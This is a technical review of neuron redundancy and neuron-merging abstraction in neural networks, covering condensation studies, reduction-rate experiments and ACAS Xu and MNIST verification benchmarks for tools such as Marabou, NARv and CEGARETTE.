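In small networks without bias terms, 10 to 30% of training runs ended with at least two neurons that had identical input weights. Adding bias terms, which most networks have, eliminated almost all of these duplicates.

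### Neurons with aligned input weights

We can prove that two neurons are similar if their weights align, whereas similar activations on data are only evidence of it. If the input weights and constant of one ReLU neuron are a positive multiple of another's, the neurons are scaled copies and can be merged without error. The tendency of neurons to align during training is called "condensation".

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) describe condensation in several kinds of network in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. Very small initial weights encourage it, as does dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In one example, a layer of 100 ReLU neurons starts with weights of typical size 0.0001, whereas common default settings would give about 0.1. Such small initial weights slow training considerably. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer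 showed clear groups and the first layer much weaker ones. Xu, Zhang and Zhou don't expect extreme condensation in every network, and they warn that merging can harm accuracy without it.

Weight decay can produce the same effect from large initial weights. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with one input and 200 hidden neurons on four data points. The network fitted the data within about 450 epochs (passes through the data), when its neurons still pointed in many directions. By epoch 80,000 they had formed tight groups. This supports Doimo and colleagues' finding that weight decay matters, and here the groups do consist of near-copies. But the example is tiny, and the groups took well over a hundred times as long to form as the network took to fit the data.

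### Larger models

Measurements of language models from 2025 and 2026 agree with the older studies that the share of redundancy grows with width. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of their feed-forward layers, which are much like the hidden layers of an ordinary network. They computed two measures of how many independent directions the activations use, one that mostly reflects the strongest directions and one that also gives weight to faint ones. According to their fitted curves, doubling the width multiplies the first measure by only 1.3 to 1.5, although the fits are noisy, and the second by 1.8 to 2.1. Exact copies of the old neurons would increase neither measure, so the added neurons are not all exact copies. The extra width mainly adds faint directions, roughly as expected from neurons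 that share a signal but have independent noise.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.8. In the first, middle and last blocks of each model, they found a total of 907,352 such pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. Each Llama block has 11,008 of these neurons, so about one pair in 8,400 within a block meets the threshold. Pair counts exaggerate the number of neurons involved, since a single group of about 1,350 mutually correlated neurons would account for the whole Phi-2 figure. Neurons with a correlation of 0.8 are also far from duplicates, because 36% of one neuron's variance remains unexplained by the other.

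The same study found that in OPT-6.7B, a language model with ReLU neurons, about 23% of the neurons in the first block output zero on all the data. These neurons are candidates for pruning, but a sound method can delete one only after showing that it outputs zero throughout the input region.

Merging neurons is a more direct test. *DOTResize* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) combined neurons with similar activations to shrink the vectors that pass between a language model's layers. It measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 20% of the width removed and no retraining, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.24 to 16.57. Deleting the neurons with the smallest activations instead raised it to 29.33. Merging kept information that deletion lost, but perplexity should have risen very little if a fifth of the neurons had been near-copies of others.

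Neurons can also compensate for one another without being candidates for merging. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model follow the word "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing any one of them made little difference on 100 test prompts, because the others partly compensated. But the six neurons are in six different layers, so abstraction cannot merge them.

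## Experiments that vary width and depth

If training fills extra width with redundant neurons, merging should remove a larger share of a wide network than of a narrow one. Researchers have tested this by training networks of several sizes on the same task and shrinking each one until its accuracy starts to fall. Extra width greatly raised the reduction rate, while extra depth hardly changed it. Most of these experiments measured only accuracy. One group also tried to carry proofs back to the original network, and found that as more neurons were merged, the proofs stopped carrying over well before accuracy fell.

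### Merging similar neurons

Ashok and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and then shrank them one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. As in their proof-transfer test, they kept one neuron from each group with similar activations. For each layer, they searched for a small number of groups that kept the network's accuracy within one percentage point of the original's.

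The table gives their results. The numbers of neurons left are averages calculated from the reduction rates.

| Network | Reduction rate | Neurons left per layer | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×50 | 5.7% | 47 | 0.10 |
| 6×100 | 13.3% | 87 | 0.10 |
| 6×200 | 30.2% | 140 | 0.10 |
| 6×300 | 39.9% | 180 | 0.20 |
| 6×1000 | 61.7% | 383 | 0.01 |
| 3×100 | 15.5% | 85 | 0.40 |
| 4×100 | 15.5% | 85 | 0.41 |
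| 5×100 | 21.2% | 79 | 0.21 |

With six layers, the reduction rate rises steadily with width, but so does the number of neurons left. Between widths of 100 and 1,000, that number grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of width. Ashok and colleagues suggest that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons to reproduce the original network's behaviour, but if that minimum were the same at every width, the number left would level off. Casper and colleagues counted prunable and redundant neurons and likewise found that the removable share and the number remaining both grow with width.

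Merging therefore does not remove all the neurons added by choosing a wider network. The reduced 6×1000 network still has about 2,300 hidden neurons, more than the 1,800 that the 6×300 network has before merging.

The figure of 383 may be too high, though. The widest network lost only 0.01 points of accuracy when the limit was one point, so it could probably have tolerated more merging. None of the networks lost more than 0.41 points, and a better search might have removed more than the table shows.

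Depth had no clear effect. The rate stayed between 13% and 21% as the number of layers went from three to six, so the total number of neurons left roughly doubled, from about 254 to 520. The difference between 21.2% for five layers and 13.3% for six has no obvious cause. Ashok and colleagues give one result per network size, with no repeated training runs, so gaps this large could be chance. The rise from 5.7% to 61.7% is much too large and regular to be chance.

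Training could still explain part of the rise. Each width required a new network, and training stopped when the loss on held-out images stopped falling, usually within ten epochs. Doimo and colleagues found their clones only in networks that had reached zero training error with weight decay. In the small example by Xu, Lin and colleagues, tight groups of neurons took tens of thousands of epochs to form. Longer training might therefore have produced more redundancy at every width. A wide network may also be further along in training than a narrow one when training stops, and this experiment cannot separate that effect from width itself.

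The 6×50 MNIST network has the same number and size of hidden layers as an ACAS Xu network. Ashok and colleagues left ACAS Xu out because their method needs training data, which is hard to obtain for those networks, and because they could not widen the networks to look for a trend. They expected abstraction to help only in large networks with redundant neurons. The 5.7% rate for the 6×50 network is consistent with that expectation, although MNIST and ACAS Xu have little in common as tasks.

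### Early and late layers

In networks with 50 to 500 neurons per layer, Ashok and colleagues found that merging removed more neurons from the later layers than from those nearer the input. They could shrink layers 4, 5 and 6 to about 30 neurons each, whatever the starting width.

This result must come from a looser accuracy limit than the one in the table. Cutting the last three layers of a 6×300 network to 30 neurons each would remove 45% of its neurons, even if the first three layers stayed intact, but the table lists a reduction of only 39.9%. The text accompanying the result mentions the one-point limit, but the figure's caption gives a final accuracy of about 95%, which probably means a larger loss. With the stricter limit, the later layers would have to keep more neurons, and their final size might depend on the starting width.

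Ashok and colleagues conjecture that the early layers do most of the necessary processing and the later ones pass on information with few dimensions. They did not test this, but Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) examined a similar idea in *The Tunnel Effect*, for reasons unrelated to verification. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to find how early in the network the answer becomes easy to predict. They also counted the independent directions in which each layer's activations vary, ignoring those with very little variation.

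In a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier for the fourth layer already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In the later layers, the number of directions fell to about ten, the number of classes. Making the network deeper added more layers with few directions but did not lengthen the early part.

This supports the conjecture and also suggests that the result depends on the task. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the low-dimensional part was shorter when the network had to distinguish more classes. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so experiments on them may overstate how far later layers can shrink. The later layers still contributed to accuracy, which dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset those layers' weights to their values before training.

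Activations that vary along only a few directions do not guarantee that individual neurons are similar, as with the clones that Doimo and colleagues describe. Replacing neurons with linear combinations of others may therefore work better in these later layers than merging near-copies.

The table shows no tendency for reduction rates to rise with depth, although one would expect them to if extra layers have few dimensions. Three to six layers may be too narrow a range to reveal the trend. The strict accuracy limit could also hide it, because merging in early layers uses up some of the permitted drop in accuracy before the search reaches the later ones.

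A more recent experiment seems to contradict the pattern. In *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-100 and gave each layer between 768 and 6,144 neurons. They tracked a redundancy index, which is zero when the couplings between a layer's neurons look like normally distributed noise. When the first layer had at least 4,608 neurons, its index rose during training and often ended between 1.0 and 1.2. The second layer's index rarely exceeded 0.25, however wide the layer was.

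The index does not measure how many neurons can be removed. The algorithm printed in the paper rescales the couplings before comparing them with noise, so even strong couplings score zero if they are normally distributed. The networks are also hard to compare because, with only two hidden layers and 100 classes to distinguish, they may have no low-dimensional part. Still, the experiment shows that a very wide first layer can develop structure that a narrower one lacks, so early layers may not resist merging in every network.

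### Replacing neurons with linear combinations

Chau and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiments of Ashok and colleagues, tested LiNNA in a similar way. The tool's faster version keeps the neurons whose activations vary most over a set of images and replaces each other neuron with a linear combination of the kept ones. On a 3×100 MNIST network, it preserved more accuracy than the older grouping method at every reduction rate. One would expect this if redundant neurons in trained networks are mostly mixtures of several other neurons rather than near-copies of one.

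They then varied the width of MNIST networks with four hidden layers. With 400 or more neurons per layer, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. A version of Prabhakar's bisimulation, which groups neurons by their incoming weights alone, could remove only 55%. At a width of 400, LiNNA leaves 80 neurons per layer and the bisimulation leaves 180.

LiNNA also removes a larger share of neurons from wider networks, and again more neurons remain. On Fashion-MNIST, it could remove about 50% of the neurons in a 6×50 network and 70% in a 6×200 network before accuracy began to fall, which leaves about 25 and 60 neurons per layer. Chau and colleagues judged that point by eye, so these figures are rougher than those in the table.

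The two methods also respond differently to depth. With 100 neurons per layer, LiNNA's reduced networks became slightly more accurate with more layers, as one would expect if the added layers have few dimensions. The weight-based method's results were erratic and got slightly worse with depth, which fits theoretical bounds that grow from layer to layer.

The gap between 80% and 55% has two possible causes. LiNNA uses activations instead of weights, and it replaces neurons with linear combinations instead of single representatives. Chau and colleagues separated these causes on a 5×100 network. When both methods kept one neuron per group, grouping by activations preserved more accuracy than grouping by weights. LiNNA also did worse when it used only weights. Activations therefore help whether neurons are replaced by single representatives or by linear combinations.

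Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, got the opposite result for the step that groups neurons. When they removed a large share of the neurons, grouping by weights preserved more accuracy than grouping by activations. Activations were still useful in the next step, calculating the weights of the neuron that replaces each group. Their networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and used the sigmoid activation function, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. They averaged the results over ten training runs.

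The disagreement may be due to the activation function or to which weights are compared. Kuniya and Ohkubo compared neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights, while the bisimulation uses only incoming ones. A neuron's outgoing weights contain information about its effect on the next layer that is missing from its activations.

Grouping neurons by their activations on random noise instead of training images made the reduced networks much less accurate. Neurons that behave alike on one kind of input may therefore differ on another, so a proof cannot rely on samples alone.

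LiNNA had its weakest result on the widest network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with three layers of 100 neurons, accuracy stayed fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with three layers of 2,500 neurons, there was no such plateau. Chau and colleagues suspect that this is because fully connected networks are hard to train on CIFAR-10. A network that performs poorly on its task may need most of its neurons, however many it has. The ResNet50 in which Doimo and colleagues found no clones had not fully fitted its training images either. Width relative to the difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the number of neurons.

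Chau and colleagues also studied which removed neurons are most important to restore. They removed half the neurons from several MNIST networks, collected 1,000 images whose labels had changed, and restored neurons until each image regained its original label. One procedure tried every removed neuron and chose the most helpful. It typically needed only one or two neurons per image, and most of them came from the first layer. Two procedures that needed less computation spread their choices more evenly, but they also favoured the first layer in deeper networks. These results agree with the finding that early layers are the hardest to shrink. They are weak evidence of how much refinement a proof would need, because correcting one image is much easier than removing every spurious counterexample from a region.

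### Average error in wider networks

In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) also found that pruning causes less error in wider networks. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different widths and pruned the same share of each. To explain the result, they proved bounds for pruning single weights and whole neurons, without any assumptions about the data.

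Their method replaces a weight with a random value whose average equals the original weight. The average change in the loss then has only a second-order part, which is smaller than the first-order part that this removes. The method repeatedly picks the weight for which the second-order part is smallest. Since the bound holds for the average over the random choices, at least one pruned network must satisfy it.

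The bounds limit the average loss, whereas sound abstraction needs a limit on the error for every input in a region. El Cheairi and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis that required the pruned network to stay close to the original on every input in a ball. It could guarantee this only if the share of weights removed shrinks towards zero as the network grows. They consider that requirement too strict because people usually judge a network by its average performance. Verification cannot drop the requirement, so its theoretical guarantees hold for much less pruning. The earlier analysis assumed independent random weights, so it does not rule out better results for trained networks.

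*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the effective rank of each layer's activations during training. This is roughly the number of directions that matter, given how strongly the later layers amplify them. In fully connected MNIST networks, this number fell sharply during training, and it fell faster and further in wider networks. In the largest network, it fell by a factor of about 300. Like the counts by Masarczyk and colleagues, this shows that wide layers use few directions on the data, but it does not show that their neurons stay close to those directions on every input in a region.

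### How much merging a proof survives

Ashok and colleagues removed 39.9% of the neurons from a 6×300 network, or about 718 of 1,800, when accuracy was the only condition. But in their proof-transfer test, no proof carried over to the original network once 19.4% of the neurons were gone.

DeepPoly could still verify the reduced network itself for nearly all the images. The proofs failed because the allowance for the merging error had become too large.

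The six tested versions differ only in how many neurons were removed from layers 3 and 4. All six also had 100 neurons removed from layer 5 and 100 from layer 6, and kept the first two layers intact. The table gives the number of images, out of 200, for which the proof carried over.

| | 25 removed from layer 4 | 50 removed from layer 4 | 100 removed from layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15 removed from layer 3** | 195 | 195 | not tested |
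| **25 removed from layer 3** | 190 | 190 | 63 |
| **50 removed from layer 3** | not tested | not tested | 0 |

Removing ten more neurons from layer 3 made five proofs fail, while removing 25 more from layer 4 made none fail at first. But increasing the number removed from layer 4 from 50 to 100 made 127 proofs fail. This is probably because many images have similar safety margins, so their proofs fail together once the allowance exceeds those margins. A small increase in the reduction rate can therefore make a useful abstraction useless, and this can't be predicted from the reduced network's accuracy.

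Layers 5 and 6 kept 200 neurons each in all six versions, compared with about 30 when accuracy was the only condition. Ashok and colleagues did not try removing more neurons from these layers while leaving layers 3 and 4 nearly intact. Doing so might have given a higher sound reduction rate, because errors in late layers pass through fewer weight matrices.

LiNNA's errors also suggest why accuracy is a poor guide. Chau and colleagues also compared errors on test images with errors on the images used to build the abstraction at higher reduction rates. Even with 90% of the neurons removed, the typical ratio stayed below 0.3 in all cases but one, while the largest ratio rose steadily with the reduction rate. Accuracy depends mostly on typical errors, but a proof has to allow for the largest. They did not verify any of their reduced networks, so it is unknown how much of the 80% reduction would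 still be possible if a proof were required.

The time saved was also modest. Verifying the original 6×300 network on all 200 images took 48 minutes. With a 14.7% reduction, the whole process took 36 minutes, including 18 seconds to group the neurons and transfer the proofs. With a 19.4% reduction, it still took 34 minutes, and no proofs carried over.

Ashok and colleagues also suggest verifying the reduced network and then using it in place of the original. The proof then doesn't need to hold for the original, so the reduction only has to preserve accuracy. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original 6×1000 network but finished in under 21 minutes on the reduced one. The approach works only if the owner is free to replace the network, since it proves nothing about the original.

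Ashok and colleagues tested proof transfer at only one width, so their results do not show whether the sound reduction rate rises with width as the accuracy-preserving rate does. The sound rate may not rise, because the theoretical error bounds get worse as networks get wider.

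## Benchmark results for abstraction based on weight signs

Methods based on weight signs need no allowance for merging errors, unlike the proof transfer that Ashok and colleagues tested. Their benchmark results therefore show directly how small a network can get and still yield a proof. The results differ widely, and most come from the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

### The first ACAS Xu experiments

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, a verifier built on the Reluplex algorithm, and compared it with Marabou alone. Each query had a 20-hour time limit. One experiment checked two properties of the advisories on every network, for a total of 90 queries. The other checked robustness around 20 inputs per network, with a perturbation radius of 0.1, for a total of 900 queries.

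| | Advisory queries (90) | Robustness queries (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. The original networks have 310 neurons by this count, which includes five inputs and five outputs.

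On the advisory queries, abstraction cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes, even though the final networks were larger than the originals. Merging as far as possible leaves at most 24 hidden neurons in a six-layer network, so refinement must have undone a lot of merging before these proofs succeeded.

The robustness queries needed much less refinement. Their median runtime of 0.026 seconds suggests that the typical query succeeded on a very small network, and that a minority with much larger networks raised the average network size to 104. That average leaves out the 95 queries that abstraction failed to solve, whose networks may have grown even larger.

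The choice of queries probably explains much of this success. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs for which the network scored its chosen advisory far better than the runner-up, and asked only whether the runner-up could overtake it. When the margin is that wide, verification can succeed despite a large error from merging neurons. They concluded that many networks have many unneeded neurons, but a small abstract network can also succeed when the merged neurons are quite different, as in the earlier two-neuron example with the limit of 1,500.

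The same paper also reports an average size of 268.8 neurons, 13% below 310, from its comparison of merging as far as possible with the careful variant, which stops merging earlier. This average covers the runs that merged as far as possible and finished in time. The paper does not specify which queries these were, but both main experiments also started by merging as far as possible. The same method therefore produced averages of 104, 269 and 385 neurons on the same family of networks, depending on the queries.

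### Less copying and a second way to remove neurons

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool called NARv. Among other changes to the method, NARv makes at most two copies of each neuron instead of four, so an ACAS Xu network grows to at most 600 hidden neurons rather than 1,200.

NARv can also freeze a neuron, or replace it with a constant. It sets an increasing neuron to its upper bound over the input region and a decreasing neuron to its lower bound, so the output can only rise. It then folds the constant into the next layer's biases and removes the neuron. In an example from the paper, a small network outputs 5 on some input. Merging two dissimilar neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them at its upper bound raises it only to 7. Freezing doesn't require a similar neuron to merge with, but the result is valid only for the input region used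 to compute the bounds.

At each step, NARv takes the neuron whose bounds have the lowest midpoint. It estimates the error from freezing that neuron and from merging it with each permitted partner, and chooses the option with the smallest error. It stops when a sample input violates the property on the abstract network. If the verifier later finds a spurious counterexample, NARv undoes merges and freezes until that input no longer violates the property.

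Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both variants of the 2020 method on ACAS Xu robustness queries. They ran 900 queries at each of four radii, with a one-hour limit per query. Each cell below gives the number of queries solved, then the average number of hidden neurons in the final networks for those queries.

| Radius | NARv | 2020 method, careful start | 2020 method, merging as far as possible |
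|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888; 271 | 892; 860 | 884; 828 |
| 0.02 | 881; 210 | 815; 882 | 731; 824 |
| 0.03 | 893; 212 | 497; 887 | 368; 784 |
| 0.04 | 886; 229 | 327; 884 | 233; 684 |

NARv removed 10 to 30% of the original 300 hidden neurons, while the 2020 method more than doubled their number. The 2020 method solved far fewer queries at larger radii, and the ones it still solved were probably the easiest, so the fall from 828 to 684 in the last column doesn't mean that larger radii made abstraction easier.

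Liu and colleagues name the fourfold copying as one of the main reasons for the old method's poor results, but copying alone can't explain them. At radius 0.01, all three versions solved nearly every query, so their sizes are comparable. The version that merges as far as possible ended with 828 of up to 1,200 neurons, or 69%. The same share of 600 would be 414, still more than the original 300. NARv ended with 271, or 45% of 600, so freezing or the better choice of steps must have helped too. The paper does not test these changes separately.

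### Why the reported sizes conflict

On robustness queries, the 2020 method ended with an average of 104 neurons in the original experiments and 684 to 887 in the rerun. The most obvious differences between the experiments should have lowered the rerun's average. The rerun used smaller radii, which should make a query easier, and a shorter time limit, which should have excluded queries that needed many rounds of refinement. Both experiments made four copies of each neuron, so copying cannot account for the gap.

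The choice of queries is a more plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues required the whole classification to stay the same, so none of the four rival advisories could overtake the chosen one. Elboher and colleagues checked only the runner-up, on inputs where it was far behind. The rerun's queries may have had much smaller margins, but neither paper tests this explanation.

The papers also report conflicting results on which starting point is better. In 2020, merging as far as possible was almost always faster than the careful start. In the rerun, merging as far as possible was slower on average at every radius and solved fewer queries.

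Two later papers also report different timeout counts for the 2020 method. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, ran it on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with a two-hour limit, and 116 timed out. Cohen and colleagues ran it on what appear to be the same queries, with the same limit and processor model, and report 501 timeouts. Neither paper explains the difference. It may come from the software version or the way the queries were encoded, and the same could be true of the conflict over sizes. Because these conflicts are unresolved, no single published figure is a reliable measure of how far ACAS Xu networks can shrink.

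### Abstraction helps more on harder queries

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with plain Marabou on two image classifiers, a 2×256 MNIST network and a 6×100 CIFAR-10 network, but not on ACAS Xu. They used 25 queries per radius for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten hours per query.

| Network | Radius | Solved by Marabou alone | Average time | Solved with NARv | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
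| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 | 60 s | 25 | 100 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 22 | 7,085 s | 25 | 972 s |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 15 | 17,063 s | 25 | 2,458 s |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 7 | 28,465 s | 20 | 8,057 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 8,824 s | 12 | 1,582 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 4 | 28,516 s | 8 | 12,545 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0 | 36,000 s | 7 | 15,242 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0 | 36,000 s | 7 | 15,201 s |

At the smallest MNIST radius, Marabou took only a minute on its own, and abstraction made it slower. At radii of 0.03 and above, abstraction cut most of the running time and let Marabou solve more queries. All four MNIST rows use the same network, so its redundancy cannot explain why abstraction hurt in the first row and helped in the others.

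Whether a query is easy also depends on the verifier. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another verifier, Planet, which took an average of 366 seconds without abstraction and 119 seconds with it at the smallest MNIST radius. The overhead of abstraction is worthwhile when the verifier would otherwise take several minutes, but not when it would take only one minute.

Abstraction cut Marabou's average time on MNIST by 86% at a perturbation of 0.03, the largest reduction, and by 72% at 0.05. Liu and colleagues estimate that this network is robust up to about 0.06, so safety margins at 0.05 are probably thin and leave less room for errors from merging neurons. The time limit could also explain the smaller reduction, because the averages count an unsolved query as only ten hours, and Marabou alone failed to solve 18 of the 25 queries at 0.05.

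Switching verifiers could matter more than adding abstraction. At radius 0.05 on MNIST, Planet without NARv solved all 25 queries in an average of 1,276 seconds, while Marabou with NARv solved 20 and took over six times as long. On CIFAR-10, Marabou solved more of the 48 queries than Planet, both without NARv (16 versus 1) and with it (34 versus 21).

These experiments show that abstraction can speed up verification of networks other than ACAS Xu. However, the published results for the image classifiers omit the sizes of the abstract networks, so they do not show whether the wider MNIST network lost a larger share of its neurons.

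### Improving the loop without changing the merging

Two extensions of the 2020 method provide a partial test of whether the ACAS Xu networks themselves are the main obstacle. If they are, better handling of the same merged networks should bring little benefit.

The basic loop starts each verification from scratch, even though the refined network is almost the same as the previous one. Residual reasoning reuses some of the earlier work. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists when a merged increasing neuron is on. After refinement splits that neuron in two, no counterexample can exist with both parts on, so the verifier can skip that case. This inference is valid only if the verifier has made the same choices for neurons in earlier layers and, in later layers, has already set every increasing neuron to on and every decreasing neuron to off.

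Elboher, Cohen and Katz tested residual reasoning on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries. The number of timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The average number of search states per query fell by 21.5%, from 7.2 to 5.6, but keeping the records used nearly 10% of the running time. Residual reasoning was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, with differences of up to five seconds counted as ties. The average search had only about seven states to explore, so there was little repeated work to avoid.

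The other extension, CEGARETTE, seemed to bring a much larger gain. Cohen and colleagues change the property along with the network. In their two-neuron example, the property is that the original network N never outputs more than 800. N outputs at most 714 and the merged network A outputs at least 1,400, so A's output is always at least 686 higher than N's. Proving that A never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486 is therefore enough. A's maximum is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

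The number of ACAS Xu robustness queries finished within two hours rose from 397 to 851 with the same merging and the same verifier. A short calculation shows that the gain has a simpler source, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the method was the limit.

Let l be the computed lower bound on A and u the computed upper bound on the original network N. When l > u, CEGARETTE raises the threshold from c to c + l − u. Suppose the verifier proves that A(x) ≤ c + l − u for every input. Since A(x) ≥ l, this implies l ≤ c + l − u, so u ≤ c. That inequality already proves the property for N without any abstraction. In the example, u is 714 and c is 800.

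If u is above c, every input is a counterexample on the merged network both before and after the change. Raising the threshold can therefore help only with queries that the bounds on the original network already settle, apart from chance effects on the verifier's search.

The experiments fit this calculation. When Cohen and colleagues used the loosest of three ways to compute bounds, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, as many as the old method. With a tighter way, it finished 851. Most of the 454 extra queries were probably easy on the original network, and merging had made them hard. A tool could settle such queries by checking the original network's bounds before merging. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar step for easy queries.

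The number of finished queries rose from 396 to 576 on an MNIST network with five hidden layers and from 230 to 718 on one with six, but fell from 595 to 529 on one with fifteen. Cohen and colleagues attribute the drop to the unpredictability of such verifiers. Depth may also have contributed, because computed bounds usually get looser with each layer, and looser bounds settle fewer queries.

The earlier abstraction method was therefore the obstacle on the ACAS Xu queries that CEGARETTE newly solved. Those queries needed no merging, so solving them does not show that the networks contain many neurons that could merge. Neither extension's experiments include Marabou without abstraction, so they also do not show that abstraction saved time overall. The clearest evidence of a benefit on ACAS Xu is still the 2020 result on advisory queries.

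### Are ACAS Xu networks too compact?

Ashok and colleagues expected abstraction to help only large networks with redundant neurons. The ACAS Xu networks are small relative to the table they replace, so they may well have few redundant neurons.

NARv's results give this argument some support. NARv does less copying and can remove neurons by freezing as well as merging, but its reduced networks still had 70 to 90% as many neurons as the originals. Some of the reduction came from freezing, which does not depend on duplicates, so merging similar neurons may account for only a small part of it.

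In the robustness results from 2020, the final networks had a third as many neurons as the originals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument, because those queries had wide margins, and a very coarse approximation can be enough when the margin is wide. Even compact networks, in which no two neurons are alike, could give these results.

Compactness also cannot explain why different methods give different results on the same networks. At radius 0.01, NARv and the 2020 method solved almost the same number of queries, but one ended with 271 hidden neurons and the other with 828 or more. Much of the poor record on ACAS Xu therefore comes from how the methods copy and remove neurons.

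A more limited claim is still plausible, namely that ACAS Xu networks have few near-duplicate neurons and that the savings depend mostly on the query's margin. Testing it would require measuring how similar the neurons are, or training wider networks on the same table and repeating the queries. None of the papers on sign-based abstraction does either.

### How the old baselines compare with current verifiers

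Abstraction made Marabou faster on many hard queries, but verifiers have improved far more since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding 47 counterexamples. In 2020, with a limit about 600 times longer, Marabou solved 35 of 90 advisory queries alone and 58 with abstraction. Elboher and colleagues based their queries on the same ten properties as the competition.

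The three tools were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. All three tools ran on graphics processors, whereas the older experiments used ordinary processors, but hardware is not the whole explanation, because nnenum solved 183 of the 186 queries without a graphics processor. SuperSimple solved 92 by searching for counterexamples and then computing linear bounds, without splitting any neurons into cases. About half of these queries therefore no longer need a search through ReLU states.

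Marabou did not take part in the 2026 competition, and none of the descriptions of the thirteen competing tools mentions merging neurons. Marabou may not have been the strongest baseline even when Liu and colleagues tested NARv. They chose it as the most efficient tool in the 2021 competition, but Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that Huan Zhang's team, which develops α,β-CROWN, had won every year since 2021. Marabou may have led on a narrower measure than the overall score.

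Abstraction saved time when the verifier needed several minutes or more, but the best tools now solve every ACAS Xu query in less than two minutes. The old speed-ups therefore do not show that merging would help a current verifier. Sign splitting could slow a current verifier down, because it can turn one unstable neuron into several, and after merging, these neurons no longer have to switch on and off together.

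Some queries on wider networks are harder. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses fully connected 7×250 ReLU networks for image classification, and the best tools solved 152 of 180 queries within a short time limit. The sign-based methods apply to these networks, so the 28 unsolved queries would be a more informative test of merging than ACAS Xu.

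## Benchmark results for abstraction tied to an input region

Sign-based merging gives bounds that hold for every input, although a query concerns only some of them. Ladner and Althoff (2025) instead build a new reduced network for each query, which lets them avoid copying neurons and use any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

### How the merge works

The method goes through the network one layer at a time:

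1. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's output over the query's region.
2. Collect neurons whose whole range [l, u] lies within a tolerance δ of a common value y.
3. Delete these neurons, multiply their ranges by their outgoing weights, and add the results to the constants of the next layer.

Let B be the set of collected neurons and wⱼᵢ the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. The constant bⱼ then becomes an interval:

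bⱼ + Σ wⱼᵢ × [lᵢ, uᵢ], summed over all i in B.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives a small example with five hidden neurons and one output. Three of the neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Merging them deletes all three and adds −5 × [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's constant. The other two neurons have the ranges [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and the weights −5 and 1, so the output lies between −0.25 and 0.65. (The paper prints −0.05 to 0.45, which does not follow from its own figures.)

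The width added to neuron j's constant is the sum of |wⱼᵢ| × (uᵢ − lᵢ), so narrower ranges add less width. The value y does not appear in the formula because each neuron contributes its own range.

Interval arithmetic on the original five neurons gives the same output range as the merged network. Merging loses precision only if the verifier tracks how neurons vary together. If one input raises two neurons whose effects on the output cancel, such a verifier can account for the cancellation only while both neurons are in the network. Ladner and Althoff use CORA, a verifier of this kind.

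The choice of y still affects which neurons the method collects. For fully connected networks, Ladner and Althoff normally use the values at which the activation function levels off: 0 for ReLU, 0 and 1 for sigmoid, and −1 and 1 for tanh. For convolutional networks, they use the midpoint of each neuron's range and require at least two neurons per group. A search then finds the tolerance that leaves the desired share of neurons.

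### Fully connected networks

This method removed 85 to 95% of the neurons from three MNIST networks, which had two, four and six layers of 256 ReLU neurons each. Ladner and Althoff used 100 correctly classified images, a perturbation radius of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01. Most of the remaining neurons were in the early layers, as in the experiments that only preserved accuracy.

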